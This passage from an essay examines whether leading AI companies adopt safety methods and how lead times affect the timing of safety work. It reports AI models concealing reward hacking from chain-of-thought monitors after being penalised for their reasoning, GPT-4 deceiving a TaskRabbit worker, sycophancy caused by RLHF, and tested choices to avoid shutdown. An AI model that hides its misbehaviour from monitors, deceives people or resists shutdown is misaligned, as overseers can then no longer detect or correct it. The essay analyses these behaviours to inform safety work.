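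A more extreme version of the optimistic answer is that a solution isn't finished until it can convince the companies. They don't want to die, so if researchers show them how to build an AI that won't kill them and prove that it works, they will use it. This makes adoption easy by definition, but it makes the solution much harder to find. It also assumes that the companies have time to study the proof and don't suspect a trick, which might not be true of two governments in a military crisis.

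*Reshaping the AI Industry* considers a hypothetical solution that works but adds 10% to the computing needed to train a model. Developers might all adopt it, they might all ignore it, or the leading companies might promise to use it as soon as their models became dangerous and then misjudge when that was. The last possibility is the most worrying because it would look like success. The companies would agree with the safety group and sign a pledge, then carry on as before until it was too late.

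Another commenter thought that companies would adopt a cheap solution even if they didn't care about safety, because they could advertise it. But what they built might have little to do with the original, which the commenter compared to software companies that claim to use "agile" methods. If the solution were expensive, large companies might lobby to make it compulsory to drive out smaller competitors, then replace it with a version that keeps the paperwork and leaves out the inconvenient parts.

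The evidence so far, from InstructGPT and the classifiers, best fits the view that whether a leader uses a solution depends on how much the leader would have to give up to use it. Nobody has yet offered the leaders a proven solution to the full problem, so how they would respond to one is still a guess.

A safety solution could even do harm if only some companies adopt it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that cautious companies will adopt more outside safety work than reckless ones. If that work slows the cautious companies down, a reckless company becomes more likely to build the most dangerous systems first.

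Suppose a cautious company has a 60% chance of building first and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. Its reckless rival has a 40% chance of building first and a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it does. The total risk is 18%. A new method then halves the cautious company's risk to 5% but slows it down, and the rival ignores the method. If the cautious company's chance of building first falls to 55%, the total risk falls to about 16%. If it falls to 40%, the total risk rises to 20%. The method reduces the total risk only if the cautious company's chance of building first stays above 48%.

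These numbers are invented, but they show that a safety method can slow a careful company down a fair amount and still be worthwhile. The argument is strongest against methods that are slow and only slightly useful. It also depends on there being no strong policy effort to make the reckless company adopt the method, which *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* includes as a premise.

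### Should a safety group publish?

A leader can't use a method it hasn't seen, which is a reason to publish. But in 2013 Muehlhauser worried that people could use knowledge about safe AI to build unsafe AI, and thought that somebody would. Yudkowsky estimated that giving an AI the right goals was only about 10% of the work. The other 90% was building the rest of the AI rigorously enough that it would keep those goals as it improved itself.

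If Yudkowsky was right, 90% of a complete safety theory would also be instructions for building a very powerful AI. A leader unconcerned about safety could use that 90% and replace the goals with its own, or ignore the goals altogether. Yudkowsky said he would find open research much more attractive if he could imagine a way for everyone to know how to build a safe AI without somebody having known how to build an unsafe one five years earlier.

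Karnofsky replied that the problem was too hard for MIRI. He thought it needed a large field of brilliant academics, like string theory, and that a small team working privately had essentially no chance. So he thought MIRI should convince AI researchers that the danger was real, and persuade them to work on it and to be careful at the same time. He pointed to past cases where people agreed not to do certain things with a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often after a government took control of it. This was more a hypothesis than a finding, since he also said it would be good to look for historical examples.

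Publishing a result makes more sense when the leader is likely to use the safety part. Suppose that publishing would bring powerful AI forward by six months, and that each lost month of preparation lowers the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point. The lost time then lowers the chance by three points. If the result would raise the chance by ten points when the leader uses it properly, publishing is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 30% likely to do so. If the leader is only 10% likely to, publishing lowers the chance of a good outcome by two points on average. The numbers are again invented, but the reasoning explains why Karnofsky, who expected developers to become serious, was more comfortable with open research than Yudkowsky was.

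Events have mostly supported Karnofsky on secrecy. The leading companies reached their present capabilities without MIRI's unpublished results, and MIRI's largest research effort mostly failed, by its own director's account. Publishing the results would therefore probably have done little harm. Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the work or building on it. Leike argues that researchers should share progress on alignment freely, because everyone benefits if AI is better aligned.

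But practical methods, which are the ones companies use, could strengthen a leader unconcerned about safety too. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that support alignment work in the public interest, points out that alignment matters commercially as well as for safety, and that supporting it may have adverse effects. The methods companies adopt most readily may also help them sell more AI and build the next model sooner.

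A safety group can reduce this problem by first publishing descriptions of how models misbehave, or tests that detect the misbehaviour, because these usually do less to make AI more capable than better training methods do. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' failures, and Amodei argues that this lets other companies watch for the same problems. Publishing a test is also an easy way to reach an unconcerned leader, which can run it on its own model without first agreeing that AI is dangerous.

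## Which safety methods have the leaders adopted, and why those?

The leading developers already use several methods that people worried about AI safety proposed, so we can check arguments about adoption against what happened. Four of these methods have a long enough history to follow: training on human judgements, tests for dangerous abilities, published safety frameworks, and a rule against penalising what a model writes while it reasons. Customers notice the effects of training on human judgements whenever they use a chatbot, but most will never notice the other three methods.

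### Training on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from safety researchers inside the companies. The 2017 paper that made it practical for modern neural networks had six authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei. They wanted to train AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In their best-known example, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

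A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip or answer a score r that predicts people's choices. The usual formula is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to 73%. The main model then produces answers for the reward model to score, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. People only have to judge a small sample because the reward model scores the rest.

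OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for InstructGPT in January 2022 and for ChatGPT that November. Anthropic published its own version in April 2022. In 2023 Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models, and Alibaba used RLHF for its Qwen models. RLHF took about six years to go from a safety paper to general use, including by companies with little interest in the problem the paper addressed.

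RLHF was cheap for what it did. Leike estimated that InstructGPT added only modestly to GPT-3's development cost, and the finished model costs no more to run. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, such as translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. RLHF also met the conditions for adoption described in the previous section: it was compatible with the leaders' own networks, anyone could talk to the model and see that the method worked, and the people selling the product wanted it as much as the safety staff did.

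It is less clear how much RLHF improved safety. It trains a model to give answers that people like, including flattering ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model far too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Does alignment pay for itself?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on LessWrong, argues that safety researchers should look for methods like RLHF, which have a "negative alignment tax" because they make a system more capable as well as better aligned. Like the windfalls described earlier, such methods appeal even to a company that sees no danger. The post accepts that the leading companies probably adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, and regards that as the reason to favor methods like it.

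A 2022 Anthropic paper found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made large models more capable. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, lost some ability. A researcher who had tested only small models would have concluded that alignment makes models less capable.

One good objection in the comments under the post is that refusing harmful requests still makes a model less useful to the people who make those requests, so a company could train for helpfulness alone and probably get a more capable product. RLHF as a whole may be profitable even if its safety part is not.

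Another reader would count only the methods that make the product worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aligning a system takes ten methods. Nine each make the product 1% better, and the tenth makes it 15% worse. All ten together make it about 6% worse, but a company can adopt the nine without the tenth, and adding the tenth would then make its product 15% worse. The same reader noted that money spent on alignment could be spent on something else. If $10 million spent on alignment makes a model 2% better, and the same money spent on ordinary improvements would make it 5% better, the company has given up a further 3% improvement by choosing alignment.

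Companies unconcerned about safety adopt methods that earn back their cost, so most methods in wide use will be ones that do. Because of this selection effect, we can infer very little from them about the methods that have not been adopted.

A harsher objection is that RLHF may have made things worse. It helped turn a text predictor into a product people would pay for, and the revenue and excitement helped fund the next models. Christiano replied in 2023 that RLHF had mattered less to the companies' income than critics thought, and that somebody would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He is probably right that the method was too simple to stay undiscovered for long. But ChatGPT started a race within months, so even a small acceleration at that point could have mattered, though we can't know what would have happened without RLHF.

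Alignment pretraining is the best recent candidate for another cheap safety method. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, some of which is about AI systems that lie or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up behaviour from such stories by training models with 6.9 billion parameters and varying only the training text about AI.

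They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. The results below are for questions on topics that the added documents covered.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
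| Ordinary text plus 1% documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Training on added documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions the documents did not cover. Much of the benefit remained after Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents about well-behaved AI.

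The method lowered average scores across seven standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. The extra documents add about 1% to the training text, and the finished model costs no more to run. A company can get most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so it could try the method on a model it already has.

An unconcerned leader might still reject the method. A four-point loss equals the gap between Anthropic's and Google's best models on the independent index mentioned at the start, although that index measures different things. The loss might shrink in larger models, as it did with RLHF. The evidence for the benefit is also a little odd. After the further training, the model first trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one, which is not what we would expect if models simply imitated the text they were trained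 on. Choosing the good answer from two options is also much easier than behaving well during a week of unsupervised work.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

People outside the companies did more to develop tests for dangerous abilities than they did to develop RLHF. In 2022 Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, set up a team to find out whether a language model could copy itself, get money and avoid being shut down. The team, now a separate organisation called METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. GPT-4 could not manage the whole task, but it did get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. A few months later, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere jointly proposed making such tests a standard part of development.

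The leading developers now run many safety tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists tests of whether the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people, automate AI research, or escape human control. Independent testers also examined several of these areas.

Developers have been less reliable about publishing the results. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, although it had promised governments that it would publish this kind of information. Google said it had done the testing. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre, and Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier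 model. By contrast, Google's October 2026 report on Argon is 217 pages long. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe probably explain part of the change.

A safety test takes staff and some time before release, but adds nothing to the cost of each answer. It rarely improves the product, except when it measures an AI's ability to find flaws in software, which worries the safety team but also attracts customers. Google gave Argon first to a group of "trusted cyber defenders", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*.

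Testing also commits a company to very little, because it can publish the score and release the model anyway. This helps explain why tests have spread further than the precautions they are supposed to trigger, and why companies have been slower to adopt the more demanding kinds of test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that none had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model. In such a trial, some people get the model and others get only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well they do at a dangerous task. This kind of trial is slow and expensive, but it comes closest to measuring the danger.

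Almost none of the nine had an independent review of its tests either. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing fitted in with its own use of a model, and that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. That is rather late for a danger like the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a company.

### Safety frameworks and the promises in them

A safety framework sets out which abilities would be too dangerous without extra protection, and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, based on ideas it had developed with METR, and OpenAI followed that December. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates Google's first version to May 2024. That same month, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

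According to the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai signed the promise to adopt one but have not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have none either.

A framework costs almost nothing to publish, and it may reassure large customers and regulators. The main expense comes when a model crosses a threshold and the company has to pause. Suppose a pause would cost $10 billion (these figures are also invented). If the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its models will trigger a pause in the coming year, its promise to pause has an expected cost of $200 million. If its models are much stronger three years later and the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $5 billion, so the promise looks less attractive even if everyone at the company is as worried as before.

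The companies made these promises when their models were weak and loosened them as the models approached the thresholds. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement.

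Anthropic's explanation is that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace. That is a reasonable argument, but the company could have made it just as well in 2023. Either it had not thought the argument through when it made the promise, or it did not expect to face the choice so soon.

Some of the new versions depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, among other conditions. Even so, such a promise depends on how the least careful competitor behaves. xAI's framework has thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting them to release decisions.

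The reviewers also asked who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a model without the executives' agreement.

The frameworks have still had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons because it could not rule out that its new model had reached the relevant threshold. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it added protections before release. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz finds the three leading companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them will commit to anything. Under their frameworks, the leaders have added filters and monitoring and accepted delays of weeks or months. They have not undertaken an open-ended pause, and they have now mostly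 removed the promise to do so.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

Since late 2024 the leading models have written long working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2022 the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing language models by reading this sort of reasoning. A plan to cheat may appear in these notes, where a person or another AI can catch it.

In an experiment published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing such plans. With enough of this training, it carried on cheating at its coding tasks but stopped mentioning the cheating. Mowshowitz called training on the tool you use to detect misbehaviour "The Most Forbidden Technique". Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes his rule that developers should reward or punish the final output and never the reasoning behind it.

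The idea of keeping models' reasoning readable spread quickly. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to consider how their decisions affect whether people can read a model's reasoning. Its endorsers included Sutskever, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Google now avoids training against its monitors and urges the rest of the industry to keep reasoning transparent.

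*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

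A passage from Google's safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run. Treating that as the number of shortcuts gives a rough idea of what a monitor would have seen:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
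| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The problem had grown by a quarter, but someone reading the reasoning would have concluded that it had shrunk by about a tenth, and someone counting only suspicious words would have thought it had more than halved. The hidden shortcuts had meanwhile roughly quadrupled.

The run was small and was not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, shortcuts kept appearing in the model's reasoning at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused those mentions to disappear.

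The rule is a useful test of the arguments about adoption because it doesn't make the product better. A company that follows it has to tolerate reasoning that looks bad and give up an easy way to make it look better. In return, its monitors can still detect misbehavior in that reasoning. Google also uses what its monitors catch to fix flaws in its training tasks that let models cheat, so the rule has some engineering value even for a company that isn't worried about losing control of its AI.

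Not all companies follow this rule. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several such accidents. Redwood says that training against a model's reasoning can make the model look better behaved than it is, and that later models may inherit the habit if they learn from that reasoning. It adds that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when arguing that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model reports that the company checked the whole response for harmlessness during training, including the reasoning, and rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language. The rule forbids this, though the paper came out before OpenAI's experiment.

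*The case for a negative alignment tax* cited rewarding each step of a model's reasoning as an example of a method that improves both safety and capability. Later evidence makes that a much worse example than RLHF. A method can improve the product and its safety scores while making both harder to check.

The rule is also likely to require a larger sacrifice in performance. The sacrifice is small while models do their best thinking in readable text, but a company may find that a model works better when it does more of its thinking internally. *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses OpenAI's use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a network run its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. It reports that GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor, and has more control over what it writes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,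 still treats reading the reasoning as the company's main safety method, but admits that OpenAI can rely on it less and less.

OpenAI had earlier found it reassuring that models were bad at controlling their reasoning, and titled a paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already very good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out.

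A leading developer can follow the rule against penalising a model's reasoning and still lose the ability to monitor its models by choosing a more efficient design. The willingness of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to turn down such a design is a better test of their commitment than their avoidance of the penalty.

### How the companies compare

The AI Safety Index gives the broadest comparison. Its overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

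| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
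| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers saw no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and its published tests included no data on whether its models could automate AI research. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got some credit for having dedicated safety staff, and Alibaba also got some for disclosing how its models misbehave. But the reviewers thought the Chinese companies mostly left extreme risks to their government.

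I would not put much weight on the exact scores.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* names the four that did not answer: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Careless companies may be less inclined to answer surveys, but not answering also gives the graders less to credit. Mistral objected that the method does not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Two of the 37 indicators also give companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing the 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised.

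The broad order is more believable because it matches what the companies have published. It also roughly matches their capabilities. On an October benchmark of finance, coding, legal and tax work reported by Hindustan Times, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 63% and 69%, while Meta's scored 58% and xAI's 55%. The leaders currently use more safety methods than the companies behind them. The leaders also have more money to spend on safety, and more of the researchers who care about it chose to work for them.

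The developers most likely to ignore a safety method are currently a little behind the leaders, so the problem of an unconcerned leader would most likely arise if one of them took the lead. But the leaders' own grades are unimpressive. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for keeping control of far more capable AI, and Cheng points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of its main safety goals contains no goal for alignment.

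### Theory that no leader uses

None of the four methods came from the mathematical programme that MIRI hoped would make AI safe. The institute's work on shutdown illustrates what happened to that programme. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. If the agent gives finishing its task a score of 10 and being switched off a score of 2, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button. If the scores are reversed, it has a reason to press the button itself.

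One proposed fix raises the lower score so that the agent expects 10 either way. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to include one in any new AI it builds. The paper left the problem unsolved.

An engineer at OpenAI or Google could not have used the repair even if it had worked, because a language model has no list of scores to edit. Its tendencies are spread across billions of numbers adjusted in training. MIRI's 2016 logical induction algorithm, which assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves them, is also impractical, in its case because it is far too slow to run.

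OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines under which their models should not resist correction or shutdown, and they try to train the models to behave that way. MIRI cared most about whether this behaviour would last in a more capable model, and the companies have no proof that it will.

The shutdown paper contained no finished method, so even a company that took the danger as seriously as Yudkowsky does would have had nothing to install. It would therefore be unfair to blame the leaders' lack of concern, and the alignment tax was not the obstacle either.

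## How much depends on timing?

Even a leader that wants a safety method can only use one that is finished in time. Four clocks matter, and they can run at different speeds:

- *Theory:* when a method for controlling the next dangerous system will be ready.
- *Danger:* when the leader could build that system.
- *Lead:* how long the leader could then wait before a rival builds one.
- *Concern:* when the leader becomes willing to wait.

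Suppose the leader could build a dangerous system in January 2028, and the theory will be ready in April. With a four-month lead, the leader can wait the three months it needs to and still be first, provided that it is worried by January. If its lead is only two months, a rival builds the system in March and can't control it. If the leader has a four-month lead but becomes worried only in March, it has already been running the system for two months. The theory can therefore be late by as much as the lead, but the leader must be worried by the time it can build the system, unless the early damage is small enough to repair.

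How the leader got its lead also matters. If its rivals slowed down, the extra time is a pure gain. If the leader sped up and could now build the dangerous system in October 2027 instead of January 2028, the three extra months of lead only let it wait until the original date.

### Staying within the safe range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, offers a simple model of the first two clocks. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its "safety range" is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer's AI is safe as long as the frontier stays within the safety range.

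Carlsmith names three abilities that keep a developer's capability frontier within the range it can handle safely. Safety progress extends that range. Risk evaluation lets the developer estimate where the frontier and the limit of the range are, and capability restraint lets it slow down or stop before the frontier passes the limit. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime has gone.

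Here is an example with invented numbers. In January 2027, a company's best model scores 100 on a scale of ability, and the company can safely handle models that score up to 112. Its models improve by 4 points a month, while safety research raises that limit by only 2. The company's tests are also too optimistic by 6 points.

| Date | Best model built | Level the company can handle | Level it thinks it can handle |
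|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 100 | 112 | 118 |
| July 2027 | 124 | 124 | 130 |
| October 2027 | 136 | 130 | 136 |
| January 2028, after a three-month pause | 136 | 136 | 142 |

The company stops in October, as soon as it sees a problem, but it is in danger from July until January. With accurate tests, it would have slowed to 2 points a month in July and still reached 136 in January 2028, without the six months of danger.

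A rival that has the same safety methods, is three months behind, and never slows down would also reach 136 in January 2028, so the careful company's three-month lead would give it six months of careful development. After that, the rival's AI would be beyond what anyone can handle, whatever the careful company did. If faster safety research raised the safe level by 3 points a month instead of 2, the careful company would not have to slow down until January 2028.

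Carlsmith acknowledges that his model leaves out many things. Ability isn't a single number, for example, and an unconcerned leader may know how to build something safely but still choose not to. But the leading companies now discuss rules with the same structure. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki of OpenAI in which each company would commit not to cross a capability limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone.

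### What racing does to the clocks

People who favour racing to build AGI often argue that slowing down wouldn't help alignment much, because safety researchers need powerful AI to study and to do some of the research for them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that safety research may depend on powerful AI, but reply that racing leaves less time to use it. A developer that moves twice as fast replaces each generation of AI twice as quickly, so AI of any given level can help with safety research for only half as long.

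Suppose that three more generations of AI will arrive before a dangerous fourth one, and that a developer moving at normal speed uses each for a year. The first generation does 1 unit of safety research a month, the second 3, and the third 9, for a total of 12 + 36 + 108 = 156 units. A developer moving twice as fast uses each generation for six months and gets only 78 units. If finding a way to control the fourth generation takes 100 units, only the slower developer finds one in time.

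The faster developer could make up the difference by giving safety research 28% more of its AI's time. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push developers towards giving it less, since a developer in a race wants its people and its AI to work on staying ahead. They also point out that much safety research aims to find out whether a system is dangerous. The results are of little use to a developer that won't stop for fear of falling behind.

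The same example suggests that a developer that can slow down only once should do so late in the process, because an extra month with the third generation is worth nine with the first. If it waits too long, though, its AI may be too dangerous to use for the research.

### What fits into each lead

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, sorts possible plans by how much time the people in charge are willing and able to spend on safety. The table follows this classification. "Handoff" means letting AI systems take over the work of building and aligning their successors.

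| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | 1–3 years | The US government secures a lead | A focused safety effort |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company uses up its own lead | Urgent work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
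| D | Almost none | A small team inside the company gets some computing power | Getting useful research out of the AI and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | None | Nobody makes a serious effort | Trying to get people to care |

Greenblatt's personal estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in how much people care as well as in how much time they have, so extra months alone wouldn't produce the whole improvement.

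The time available determines which kinds of safety work are worth starting. MIRI spent about seven years on its mathematical programme before its director said it had largely failed, so a similar attempt would fit only in Plan A. Even RLHF took about six years to go from a paper to general use, which is too long for Plan B unless AI does much of the work. In two to nine months, a company can do little more than apply nearly finished methods and have its AI improve them. A group outside the leading companies that expects Plan C should therefore try to have its methods ready before the lead begins to run out.

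Greenblatt and a co-author have since sketched how a company might carry out Plan C. The company keeps building until its AI is just capable enough to take over safety research, then pauses general progress and spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. It saves some of the lead because the AI will also need time to work carefully after the handoff. The company could pause earlier if its methods for controlling the AI might fail before that point. But Greenblatt and the co-author think accepting some risk of losing control at that stage is probably safer overall, because it leaves more time to make the handoff safe. They recommend the plan for a company with little time, and expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

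A company could also stop developing more capable models, let its rivals overtake it, and give them its safety research. This would free all its resources for safety and show that it is serious. But the new leader might not use the research, or might use it badly, which would leave the company in the same position as any other safety group without the best models. Its chief executive would also probably refuse to fall behind.

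### How long are the leads?

The "several-month model lead" that Anthropic partly gave up by holding back Mythos would have been enough for Plan C. A reader in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes figures from Anthropic that give a rough idea of how far ahead Mythos was. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on an index of general ability, and an early version of Mythos scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Its lead over OpenAI or Google could have been different, since they may have been ahead of their own trends.

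The lead looked shorter by November, when all three leaders released flagship models within ten days of each other. But release dates can be a poor measure of a lead, because a company may have a much better model it hasn't released. From February to June, anyone who judged Anthropic by its general releases would have underestimated it.

Tests of ability aren't precise enough to settle the question. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on a similar index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the two indexes use comparable scales, that range covers about six months of progress. A lead of two or three months could therefore be just measurement error, although some of the error should cancel out when two models take the same tests.

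Leads of a given size also disappear faster than they used to. Epoch found that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a rival that keeps up with the new pace closes the same gap in about half the time. A leader could avoid this if its AI sped up its research much more than a rival's AI sped up the rival's. METR looked for signs of such a speed-up in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with far more access than outsiders usually get. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping other developers. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret that evidence.

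At most, these figures support a lead of a few months, at the short end of Plan C. Whether a company is in Plan C or Plan D then depends on whether it would use that time for safety.

### Would the leader use its AI for alignment?

Greenblatt's two shorter plans, and the safety plans of several leading companies, rely on AI to do much of the alignment research. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies will use it that way, because most of the human researchers they already employ work on making AI more capable. He asks why, if it makes sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, companies don't put most of their human staff on it now. He expects them to keep giving the reason they give today, that a rival is only months behind, until their AI is powerful enough to kill everyone.

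A company could answer that it should change its priorities later, because today's AI is much less dangerous than human-level AI will be. Dickens would find this more convincing if companies were not already so reckless. He thinks companies that intend to put safety first when the choice becomes harder should show it by doing so now.

One reply to Dickens is that the share of effort spent on alignment may not need to change, because the alignment team would get more productive too. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on alignment, and is two years away from a dangerous system. The alignment team will do 200 years of work by then. If AI makes everyone 20 times as productive, the team does 2,000 years of work every year, but the dangerous system arrives in about five weeks, so the total is still 200 years.

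The reply therefore works only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up everything else. This could happen if a shortage of computing power held back the training of new models. If the company reached the dangerous system only five times as fast while alignment research went 20 times as fast, the team would do 800 years of work in time. But alignment researchers would also need some of the company's scarce computing power for experiments on large models.

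OpenAI's plans fit both views. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI doesn't put more effort into mathematics partly because automated alignment research is urgent. But he also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In *The AI policy window is open*, Lehane (2026) says the company's automated researchers should advance both deep learning and alignment, which leaves OpenAI free to choose almost any split between the two.

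Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a frontier model is a small step towards what Dickens wants, because it exempts alignment, security and safety work. If such a model arrived every two months, the wait would give safety researchers priority over capabilities researchers for nearly a quarter of the time. But it doesn't guarantee them any particular amount of computing power, and as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work.

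The best evidence would be how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track this, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. If a company's figures showed the share of computing power used for safety rising as AI took over more of the research, Dickens would be wrong about that company.

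### Do warnings bring concern in time?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon joined OpenAI, gave an optimistic account of how companies would come to care about alignment. He compared AI to COVID-19. In February 2020 hardly anyone seemed to be paying attention, and a few weeks later America went into lockdown. He expected increasingly frightening AI incidents to produce a similar reaction, with pressure from newspapers, employees, company boards and the national security establishment.

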